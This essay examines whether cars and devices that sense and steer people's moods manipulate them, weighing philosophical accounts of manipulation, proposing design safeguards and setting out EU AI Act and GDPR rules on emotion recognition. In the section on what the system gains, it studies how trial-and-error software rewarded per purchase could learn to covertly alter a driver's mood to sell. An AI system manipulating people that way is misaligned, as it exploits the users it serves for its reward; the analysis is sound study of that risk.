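The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by making him jealous without cause.

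This leads to a different verdict on secretly calming a driver for safety. If the driver is so furious that they are watching the van instead of the road, calming them brings both their anger and their attention closer to what the situation requires, so there is no trickery, even though they don't know what the car is doing.

Strong anger may be entirely appropriate if a driver's van has just missed a cyclist, but a camera that records only the driver's face can't determine whether it is. Similarly, a fixed target of cheerfulness doesn't suit a driver coming home from a friend's funeral, when sadness is appropriate.

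Whether calming a driver counts as manipulation then depends on whose view of the ideal is used. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) places Noggle's theory among those that focus on the influencer. In Noggle's 1996 version, a feeling is faulty if the manipulator regards it as faulty, so an engineer who sincerely believes that calm suits every driver can't manipulate anyone by calming them. Other philosophers ask whether the feeling really is faulty. Their standard seems better for a mass-produced car, because an engineer's good faith doesn't help a driver whose anger was justified.

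The sales version fails both standards if the seller knows that the offer will seem better than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's opening list of manipulative tactics includes nearly the same tactic, inducing an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. The driver feels at ease because of the music and mistakes that feeling for a good opinion of the offer.

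People commonly call nagging manipulative even though it deceives nobody, so trickery doesn't explain it. In 2025, Noggle widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgement. A car that asked six times in one drive whether it could play something soothing might manipulate the driver in this way, even if each request was honest.

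### Whether the car gives a reason

By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. He first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care.

The later version also replaces the manipulator's intention with the function of the influence. A video recommender can have the function of keeping people watching even if no engineer intended its effect on a particular viewer. This makes the account easier to apply to software than one that requires a person who intends to manipulate.

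On this account, both secret versions of the calming drive count as manipulation, because soft light doesn't reveal any reason to be calm. Whether the announced version counts depends on the message. "You have braked hard four times since the van cut in" gives the driver a reason to be calm, while "Calm mode on" only describes what is happening.

A voice can do better than a lamp by giving drivers a reason to be less angry. Harris and Nass told drivers that other people's actions on the road were unintentional, which is such a reason if it is true. But designers would still be manipulating drivers if they chose the remark only because it lowers frustration and would have used a false one just as readily. Klenk takes the same view of a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes.

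Taken literally, Klenk's definition seems to cover even a car that calms the driver on request, since its method reveals no reason to be calm. The natural reply is that the driver already has the reason and is using the car like a dimmer switch. Klenk acknowledges that his account could count too many AI systems as manipulative. Calling the car manipulative also doesn't necessarily condemn it, because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

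### What the system gains

Software that learns by trial and error could arrive at the sales version without anyone planning it, given only control of the lights and a reward for each purchase. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this kind of case. It examines four markers of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and explains why none is simple to use.

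An incentive exists if a behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training. To find one, engineers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's state. The two secret versions have very similar paths:

light and music → driver's mood → steadier driving → reward

light and music → driver's mood → purchase → reward

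An attuned system and a manipulative one both have an incentive to change the driver's mood, so finding that incentive isn't enough to tell them apart. They differ in what the change is for. An incentive may also have no effect in practice, for example if the system has too little data to learn how light affects sales.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for behaviour that looks like planning towards an objective, without implying that the software has a mind. One test they describe is to change the consequences of an action and observe whether the system adapts. If amber light stops increasing sales and blue light starts to, a system that switches to blue is probably choosing the light for its effect on sales. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

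Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. Carroll and colleagues argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't. By that definition, a car that announced it was using soft lighting to change the driver's mood would be coercive if the driver objected and couldn't stop it. "Coercion" is a strong word for lighting that leaves the driver plenty of options, but the example shows why drivers need an off switch as well as an announcement.

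To tell whether a car has harmed a driver, people have to compare how the driver feels with how they would have felt without the car's help, since anger often fades by itself. They also have to decide which changes count as harm, and Carroll and colleagues think this will be politically contentious in realistic cases.

| Version | Hidden influence | Trickery | Careless influence | Four markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
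| Requested | No | No | No, if the car is only the driver's tool | No; the driver knows and agrees |
| Announced | No, if the driver understands the message | Only if calm doesn't fit | Yes, unless the message gives reasons | Persuasion if the driver agrees, coercion if not |
| Secret, for safety | Probably | No, if the anger was excessive | Yes | Covert, with an incentive; harm uncertain |
| Secret, for sales | Yes | Yes, if the offer seems better than it is | Yes | Potentially all four |

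The accounts largely agree about the requested and sales versions. They disagree about secret calming for safety because they differ on what the fault in manipulation is. For Susser and colleagues it is the driver's ignorance of the influence, for Noggle it is a feeling that doesn't fit the situation, and for Klenk it is indifference to reasons.

### Every cabin has some effect on mood

A car has to have some level of lighting, and any level may affect the driver's mood. Carmakers could argue that, since they can't avoid influencing drivers, they may as well do it deliberately. Some defenders of nudges make a similar argument about doctors, who have to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first.

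Some influence on other people is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify using influence deliberately for any purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

The reply doesn't show that all deliberate influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues discuss software that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. Students can also ask for that influence.

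A carmaker that fits every car with the same pleasant lighting seems innocent of manipulation, since buyers can see the lighting in the showroom. Lighting that changes when a particular driver is feeling low is harder to defend, because the driver has no standard setting to compare it with and may not realise that it has changed for them.

### Moods that don't answer to reasons

A driver who is angry at a van for swerving may calm down at once on learning that it swerved to avoid a child, but no argument will lift a bad mood caused by poor sleep. If a mood doesn't respond to reasons, the car can hardly be faulted for bypassing the driver's reasoning when it changes that mood.

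This is a serious objection to any definition of manipulation that includes all non-rational influence. Few people would call a graphic film about texting while driving manipulative, even if it told them nothing new. The objection also makes Noggle's test hard to apply, because it is unclear what would make a mood appropriate when it isn't a response to anything.

Klenk answers that people often have good reasons for feelings they haven't reflected on. A driver may have a reason to be calmer, such as a frightened child in the back seat, even if the irritable mood didn't arise from any reason. The car can point out that the child is frightened, or at least leave the driver free to notice it.

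Moods also affect decisions. Susser and colleagues cite evidence that a person's mood can alter how strongly particular biases affect them, and they can easily imagine digital tools detecting and using these differences. Changing a person's mood may therefore be harmless in itself but still lead to manipulation if someone uses the new mood to influence what the person does next. A lamp that cheers up a tired person at home, when nobody is trying to sell them anything or influence a decision, is much less concerning than the same lamp in a shop.

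### Friends and parents

People soothe each other all the time without announcing it. A friend in the passenger seat turns the radio down, and a parent distracts a crying child with a toy. If this is acceptable, it seems unfair to hold a car to a stricter standard.

Several philosophers agree that such behaviour is manipulative but deny that this makes it bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen, who argues that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to smooth a conversation is manipulation. He concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Sarah Buss makes a related argument about courtship, which often involves behaviour that people could fairly call manipulative. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate young children but suspects that this is often permissible, since the children don't yet grasp reasons well.

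A car might still need to meet a stricter standard than the friend. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary. The driver can see the friend's hand on the radio, tell them to leave it alone and ask why they did it. The friend also shares the danger and has nothing to sell. A carmaker has a commercial relationship with the driver, an adult who can understand reasons.

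Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of too much influence, and contrasts it with the vice of too little, such as failing to stop a drunk guest from driving home. By the same reasoning, a car that detected a dangerously enraged driver and did nothing wouldn't necessarily be more respectful than one that intervened. The car could intervene openly, as a good host would.

### Consent on delivery day

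A buyer might agree to "adaptive comfort" when collecting a new car. Three years later, the software has learned that this driver responds best to a certain singer, a warm seat and a sympathetic voice late in the evening. Neither the buyer nor the carmaker could have described this when the buyer agreed.

The original consent weakens over time in two ways. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system optimising over a long period has more opportunity to manipulate a person, because it can shift them through many small actions. Susser and colleagues add that people stop paying attention to technology once they are used to it. The driver therefore notices less of what the system does as it learns more about them. Someone who buys the car second-hand may never have agreed to anything.

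Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This is a partial solution, because a company may not want to honour the answers, and people may approve of a change only because it has altered what they value. Still, the two answers together are more informative than a consent box ticked when buying a car.

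Asking for permission too often would annoy drivers, and they would start agreeing without reading the question. A reasonable compromise is to ask again when something important changes, such as the sensors, methods or purpose, and to have the permission expire after a set period, such as a year.

### Secret kindness

The strongest case for secrecy is that a calmer driver could be safer and happier, and an explanation might spoil the effect.

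Susser and colleagues reply that even purely kind manipulation harms its target, because it makes it harder for people to understand themselves. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. A driver whose car secretly calmed them every evening might think they had become more patient, and be surprised when they lost their temper in a hired car without the system.

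The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an aim on someone else. In his view, this is true even when the manipulator wants to help the person reach their own goal, because the manipulator doesn't leave them free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. They could, for example, check whether drivers whose car secretly calms them are worse at explaining their own choices than drivers who know what the car is doing.

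On a common middle view, manipulation always counts against an act, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Susser and colleagues allow an exception when someone's life is in immediate danger and nothing else would save them. This exception will rarely justify steering a driver's mood, because music and light take minutes to work, and a driver who is about to crash needs automatic braking.

On an ordinary drive, a carmaker can justify calming a driver secretly only if the calming works and would fail if the driver knew about it. The first condition is doubtful for coloured light, which hasn't reliably improved driving. Some evidence also goes against the second, since false slow heartbeats reduced anxiety even in people who knew that the pulse might not be their own. If calming works about as well when the driver knows about it, a carmaker has no good reason to hide it.

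### Safeguards that don't depend on one definition

Designers can act before philosophers agree on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether that feature is a problem is more useful. The disputes above point to five safeguards, each for a different worry.

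Drivers should choose the mood the car aims for, and being left alone should be one of the options. This answers Renzo's objection to imposed aims. It also addresses much of Noggle's worry that a mood may not fit the situation, because the driver knows about circumstances the car doesn't, such as a funeral. The car can still protect other road users by openly limiting its speed or warning the driver.

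The car should make its actions visible, which is mainly what accounts that define manipulation by its secrecy require. A small icon might not be enough. Susser and colleagues argue that people can resist manipulation only if they know who is influencing them, how and why, and that standard privacy notices give too little information or too much. A car could display one short sentence as it acts, such as "Slower music, because you have been braking hard", and keep a fuller record for the driver to read when parked. The sentence would also partly meet Klenk's demand for reasons.

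Refusing has to be easy, or the driver merely has to put up with the announced version. One button press or spoken word should be enough, and the car shouldn't ask again on the same drive. Refusing also shouldn't disable anything else, since one reason people leave sensors on is that they don't know what else would stop working.

Drivers should be able to correct the car's readings. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) gives the fullest argument for this, based on a review of 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years. Of these, 53 told people what their experience meant, for example with a score, a recommended action or an emotional label. Akhtar recommends giving people material to interpret for themselves. Some of the reviewed systems already did this, presenting sensed emotion in a deliberately ambiguous form instead of telling people what they felt.

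After a drive, a car following this advice might show a timeline of hard braking and raised voices next to the traffic conditions and ask what was happening, rather than display "You are angry". The driver could answer that they had been singing. This would respect the driver's view of their own feelings and reveal errors in the sensor. Ambiguous displays are a poor idea while someone is driving, so during the drive the car should offer only a quick way to report a wrong reading.

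Akhtar also wants people's emotions to serve the people who have them, and never to be used covertly for persuasion. Thirteen of the systems, including EmotionCheck with its false heartbeat, covertly influenced people or exposed their feelings or behaviour. Fifty-six of the papers didn't mention what happened to the personal information the systems collected. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so these figures don't show how common the problems are in general. A system can fail Akhtar's standard without being manipulative. For example, a breathing guide that calms people without inviting them to think falls outside reflective computing, but it can be entirely open about what it does.

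The last safeguard is to cut every link between mood and sales, and all the accounts support it. Carroll and colleagues discuss removing a harmful incentive by limiting what a system can do or by changing its reward. They also describe protecting a "delicate state", the parts of a person, such as beliefs and moods, that designers don't want to give a system an incentive to change. A mood-steering car can't protect mood completely, because it is built to change mood. But its makers can keep purchases, advertising income and listening time out of the reward for the software that controls the lights and music.

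The line between attunement and manipulation has to cover how a system uses the moods it senses, as well as how it changes them. Susser and colleagues describe a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people suspected of having depression only at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. They call this manipulative, although the psychiatrist did nothing to cause the low mood. A car that waited until its driver was miserable before offering a detour for comfort food would be doing much the same thing, even if it never adjusted its lights to change the driver's mood.

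## European rules on emotion recognition

European law regulates how a system senses emotion more closely than how it steers mood. The main law is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 with a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and requires the operators of some systems to tell people about them.

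The emotion recognition rules that apply to a system depend on whether it recognises emotion in the legal sense, whether anyone will use it at work or in education, and whether an exception applies. The Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), don't depend on what a system senses.

### A definition based on the data

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to work out people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data, such as an image of someone's face, that come from technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions.

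The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treat voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity as biometric. They count software that infers emotion from how someone types as emotion recognition, but not software that infers it from the words typed.

Kia's exhibition cabin, which used facial, heart-rate and skin data, would clearly be covered. PAIR, the conversational agent that turns speech into text before estimating anything, probably isn't covered, though the draft doesn't discuss transcribed speech. It would be covered if its developers added an analysis of tone of voice.

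A music service that infers sadness only from the songs someone chooses doesn't seem to use biometric data either. But the draft lists "click patterns" as behavioural biometrics, so a service that analysed the rhythm of a listener's taps and skips would be harder to classify. Driving style is also hard to classify. The draft includes the motor skills people show while performing a task, which could cover steering and braking, but a carmaker might argue that its system measures the car rather than the driver.

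The definition depends on a system's intended purpose, so it covers even systems that read emotions badly. Under Article 3(12), that purpose comes from the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials. The provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If a provider advertises a car as sensing its driver's feelings, the advertisement therefore helps determine whether the definition applies.

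A system can also steer mood without recognising emotion. EmotionCheck measures the wearer's heart rate and taps the wrist at a slower rate, without needing to infer whether the wearer is anxious. The music player that Janssen and colleagues built is a less clear case. It steered skin temperature without identifying a mood, but the researchers chose skin temperature because they had linked it to mood.

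### Fatigue, smiles and raised voices

Recital 18, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles, lists happiness, sadness, anger, embarrassment and other feelings as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents (DATUREX, *Recital 18*).

The European Commission wants "emotion" read broadly, and warns companies not to avoid the rules by claiming to detect an angry "attitude" instead of anger. The difference between emotion and mood doesn't seem to matter legally, since the Commission's draft lists a "mood monitor" as an example of emotion recognition.

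Stress could cause disputes because the recital lists it neither as an emotion nor as a physical state. A carmaker that measures stress from a driver's pulse could call it a physical state, like fatigue. The Commission's broad reading suggests that stress would count as an emotion, but the draft's section on emotion recognition gives no example involving stress.

The recital also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The draft's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile. Similarly, a car would not be recognising emotion if it turned the music down when people spoke loudly, so that they could hear each other. It would be if it turned the music down because it inferred anger from their loud voices, even though the microphone and the response would be the same.

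The draft does not class drowsiness detection as emotion recognition, even when it uses facial expressions as well as eye closure and posture. A single cabin camera could therefore supply both a tiredness warning and music chosen in response to an angry face, and the two functions would have different legal positions.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using systems for this purpose.

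The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) lists some of their examples, including a call centre that tracks employees' anger by webcam and voice, a school that infers pupils' attention, and emotion recognition during recruitment. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports that systems that use only written text fall outside the ban.

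The workplace ban doesn't protect customers, so a call centre may analyse a caller's voice. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* adds that a business that does so needs safeguards to keep the system from detecting its workers' emotions. That could be difficult in a taxi designed to soothe its passengers, because the driver is within range of the same microphones.

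According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the exception for medical and safety reasons covers systems used solely for those reasons and doesn't extend to monitoring general wellbeing. An employer can't use it to justify a system that looks for burnout or depression.

A delivery van is its driver's workplace, so a monitor that reports the driver's anger to a manager is almost certainly illegal. A monitor used only to prevent crashes is easier to defend, but the delivery company would have to show that safety was its only reason, and there is little evidence that detecting anger prevents accidents. Fatigue detection, the usual example of a safety use, is a poor precedent for anger detection because fatigue isn't an emotion under the EU AI Act.

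Ordinary company cars could raise the same problem. An employer that gives staff cars with a mood-sensing assistant may be using it to infer emotions at work, even though the same car would be lawful for a private buyer. The safest course would be to switch the feature off before giving staff the cars. Article 2(11) also allows Member States to protect workers more strongly than the Act does.

### High-risk status for the remaining systems

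Emotion recognition systems that are not banned are generally high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. They include systems that employers are allowed to use for medical or safety reasons.

In the European Commission's draft, the example closest to mood steering is a smartwatch that measures voice and heart rate, estimates whether the wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored, and suggests ways to feel better. The draft classifies it as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result, because inferring emotions is intrusive. The Commission also cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition, a concern the recognition tests support.

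A wristband that estimates the wearer's mood and adjusts the lamps at home goes further than this watch, because it acts on its estimate without waiting for the wearer to accept a suggestion. It would therefore be odd for the rules to treat the wristband more leniently than the watch.

A company can still sell a high-risk system but must meet extra requirements. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether it could harm people under 18.

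Article 10 requires data that represent the people and setting the system is meant for. A carmaker would struggle to meet this requirement with recordings of performers in parked cars. It would also have to consider drivers like those van Elburg and colleagues excluded from their study because the software couldn't read their faces reliably.

Article 9 also requires tests to show that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose. If a company says its car calms angry drivers, it must arguably test whether drivers become calmer, as well as whether the camera recognises anger. Such tests could be the Act's most useful contribution, because companies have published little evidence that their systems change mood.

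Article 6(3) exempts systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk and only do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption. The draft describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Estimating a driver's anger and choosing music to suit seems to meet that description, so few mood-steering systems are likely to qualify for the exemption.

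The Commission's May draft leaves open the possibility of an exemption for emotion recognition, but its July transparency guidelines treat every such system as high-risk unless it is banned. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

Dividing the work between suppliers won't avoid high-risk status either. When one company's software infers anger and another's picks the song, the combination would be assessed as one system under the draft if the parts together serve a high-risk purpose.

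The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out more than three months late. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 June and that a final version would follow. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted that version by early December 2026, so the smartwatch example could still change.

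### What a notice has to tell people

Article 50(3) requires the deployer of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hire-car company, and is often not the provider.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), people must be told that they are exposed to an emotion recognition system. The notice doesn't have to explain why the system is operating or mention any other purpose for which it processes information. The Commission leaves those matters to data protection law.

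In a hire car, a notice reading "This car uses emotion recognition" would probably be enough to meet the disclosure requirement. It wouldn't need to mention that the car slows the music when it detects anger, who decided that the driver should be calm, or whether the car's estimate of the driver's mood affects which restaurants it suggests. A driver could read the notice and still not know that the car was meant to change their mood. The notice would give drivers much less information than Susser and colleagues think people need to resist manipulation.

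The notice must reach everyone exposed to the system, including children, by the time they are first exposed. It must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities, but the deployer can use writing, icons, speech or a combination. The guidelines suggest a pop-up before a computer game that captures players' emotions, but they give no example for a car or home. A dashboard icon would be of little use to a child in the back seat, while a short spoken message would reach most passengers.

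The duty to notify people still applies when a recording is analysed later. Giving notice doesn't make a banned system lawful, so an employer can't monitor its drivers' anger even if it puts up a sign.

Article 50(1) separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. The July guidelines apply this requirement to voice assistants but exclude recommender systems. A car that reads the driver's emotions and speaks in a sympathetic voice could therefore need two notices, while a music recommender that infers sadness from listening history would need neither.

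### When the rules take effect

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to notify people exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI covered through product-safety laws in Annex I |

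The high-risk duties for emotion recognition were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The regulation left the duty to notify people in place.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

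For 16 months, a hire-car company has to tell customers that a car reads emotions, but the AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet require the manufacturer to show how well the car does this.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to comply with the high-risk rules only if it is substantially modified after that date. Cars can receive software updates for years, so much will depend on which updates count as substantial modifications. A bug fix probably wouldn't, but an update that started using the driver's mood to choose advertisements probably would, because it would change the system's purpose.

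### Emotion recognition in type-approved cars

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Taylor Wessing (2025) identifies the main laws as Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. Both appear in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, which lists older safety laws whose products the Act treats differently.

That treatment comes from Article 2(2). In the amended wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and related to Section B products. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are safety components of a product, or are themselves regulated products, when that product needs an independent assessment before sale.

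Emotion recognition is high-risk under a different provision, Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The special treatment therefore seems to apply to a mood-sensing car only if its mood function is also a safety component.

A comfort feature normally isn't a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems that serve only user assistance or convenience, unless a failure would endanger people. In a separate chapter of its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission gives the example of a connected toy that recommends music. A cabin like the one in GM's patent application, which adjusts light and music to improve a driver's mood, looks similar. If so, the special treatment for safety components wouldn't apply, and the car's emotion recognition would face the full Annex III duties from December 2027.

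The Commission treats lane assistance as a safety component, even if the manufacturer offers it to improve the driving experience, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. A mood feature might also count as a safety component if a fault could endanger people, for example by suddenly flashing bright cabin lights at night, though the risk would have to be more than theoretical.

The law is much less clear about systems that calm drivers to prevent accidents, such as the one Harman patented, which replaces fast songs and can limit the car's speed when a driver seems unstable. Preventing accidents is a safety function, so the system could be high-risk under Article 6(1). It could also be high-risk under Annex III if the driver's movements count as biometric data and the system infers emotion from them.

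On a literal reading, Article 2(2) would then exempt that system from most of the AI Act, including the high-risk duties and the duty to notify people. On another reading, it limits only the duties that come from the system's role as a safety component, and those for emotion recognition still apply. Article 6(2) offers some support for the second reading because it adds the Annex III systems "in addition to" the product-safety ones.

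In *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, the vendor Modulos classifies drowsiness warnings as high-risk safety components and assumes that the duty to notify people still applies if the system also infers emotions. This is one company's interpretation, and the Commission's draft doesn't address car systems that are both safety components and emotion recognition systems.

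Under the literal reading, a carmaker could face fewer duties under the AI Act by describing mood steering as a safety measure rather than a comfort feature, even though the safety claim needs stronger evidence. Vehicle law might eventually remove this difference. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* shows how the AI Act amends aviation security law so that future technical rules take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Act makes similar amendments to other sector laws, including those for cars.

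### Private owners and their guests

Under the AI Act, someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity isn't a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts them from deployer duties. The Act therefore doesn't require a private owner to notify friends who ride in their mood-sensing car.

It is harder to say who does owe them one. The European Commission describes a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it operates, even without technical control. A manufacturer might fit this description if it runs the emotion recognition on its own servers and decides when to use it and what to do with the results. One company can be both provider and deployer.

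The guidelines' example of a computer game supports this reading. Most players are private individuals, yet the Commission expects them to be notified before the game captures their emotions. So the game company presumably owes them the notice, although the guidelines don't name the deployer.

By contrast, when a wristband or lamp does all its processing in the home, the owner decides when and how to use it after the sale, and the owner isn't a deployer. There may then be nobody with a duty to notify the owner's guests. The guidelines don't settle this, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the law. The manufacturer would still have its own duties as provider, but information in the product's instructions would seldom reach guests.

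Businesses can't use the exception for private use, so a hire-car company, hotel or care home that operates emotion recognition is a deployer. The Commission also treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings someone an economic benefit. That would include regularly letting a flat to tourists or using a mood-sensing car for ride-hailing work.

A client's home is also a care worker's workplace. If a care agency installs a system there that senses the worker's emotions, the workplace ban applies. If the client bought the same system for private use, the client has no deployer duties, and the manufacturer probably hasn't broken the ban either, because it didn't sell the system for use at work.

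### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, continues to apply alongside the AI Act. It covers personal data of any kind, including the listening histories that fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process each person's data. A car buyer's consent doesn't cover passengers. Employees' consent is usually a weak basis because they may not feel free to refuse.

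Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, often including explicit consent. The GDPR's definition of "biometric data" requires that the data allow someone to be identified, but the AI Act's does not, as the Commission explains in its draft. A camera that estimates anger without recognising the driver can therefore process biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

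If the car recognises its driver's face to load a personal baseline, the facial data would fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. The baseline would make the system more accurate but also subject it to stricter privacy rules. Inferences about health conditions, such as depression, also fall under Article 9, whether they come from a voice or a playlist.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people much of what the AI Act's notice leaves out, including who is processing their data, for what purposes and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, and how long the company will keep it. A carmaker that uses a driver's mood to choose advertisements has to disclose that purpose, but it can do so in a long privacy notice that drivers may never read. It doesn't have to tell the driver each time it changes the music in response to their mood.

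The GDPR also restricts how a company later uses the data it collects. Article 5 limits processing to purposes compatible with the original one, so a company can't freely reuse images collected for drowsiness warnings to study drivers' moods. Most of the Canadian car users whom Li and colleagues interviewed were worried about this kind of reuse. Article 21 lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop.

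Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision to soften the lighting is unlikely to qualify, but automatically raising a driver's insurance premium because of an anger score could.

Like the AI Act, the GDPR exempts individuals engaged in purely personal or household activities, but it still applies to companies that process the data for their own purposes. If all the data stays on a privately owned device and the manufacturer never has access to it, there may be no company responsible for processing it under the GDPR. This protects the owner's privacy, but it could leave a guest with nobody who is required to answer their questions.

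### Five systems classified

The table assumes that the Commission's draft guidelines survive unchanged and that the face camera serves comfort, not safety.

| System | Emotion recognition system? | Position under the AI Act | Notice under Article 50(3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face camera that chooses music in a private car | Yes, if it infers emotion from the face | High-risk; duties from December 2027 | Yes, if the manufacturer or another business is the deployer |
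| Mood inferred only from playlists | No; no biometric data | Not high-risk as emotion recognition | No |
| Drowsiness alert | No; fatigue is a physical state | Outside Annex III point 1(c); possibly a safety component, mainly under vehicle law | No |
| Anger monitor in a delivery van | Yes, if it uses face, voice or body signals | Banned, unless used solely for safety; then high-risk | Yes, if the safety exception applies |
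| Mood-sensing wristband that controls lamps | Yes | High-risk; duties from December 2027 | Unclear if the owner uses it privately and the data stay at home |

This part of the Act regulates how a system learns about a person's feelings, regardless of how the song it picks then affects the listener. The face camera would therefore be high-risk and the playlist software would not, even if both picked the same gloomy song for the same listener.

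## European rules on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could apply even to music software that uses only a listener's playlists.

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission divides the article into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets an AI system in the EU, puts it into service or uses it.
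2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists a fifth condition, a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. This link is often the hardest part to establish for mood steering.

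### Techniques that change mood

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The European Commission's examples include speech masked by other sounds, and faint physical sensations that can affect emotions. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. EmotionCheck's false heartbeat might count as deceptive if the wearer mistakes it for their own pulse. Even then, it would break the ban only if it led to a harmful decision.

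Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, often by exploiting biases or moments of weakness. One example in the guidelines, very close to mood steering, is a system that uses background audio or images to alter people's mood, for instance by making them more anxious, and so influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm. A technique can be manipulative without being hidden, because people may notice it and still be unable to resist it.

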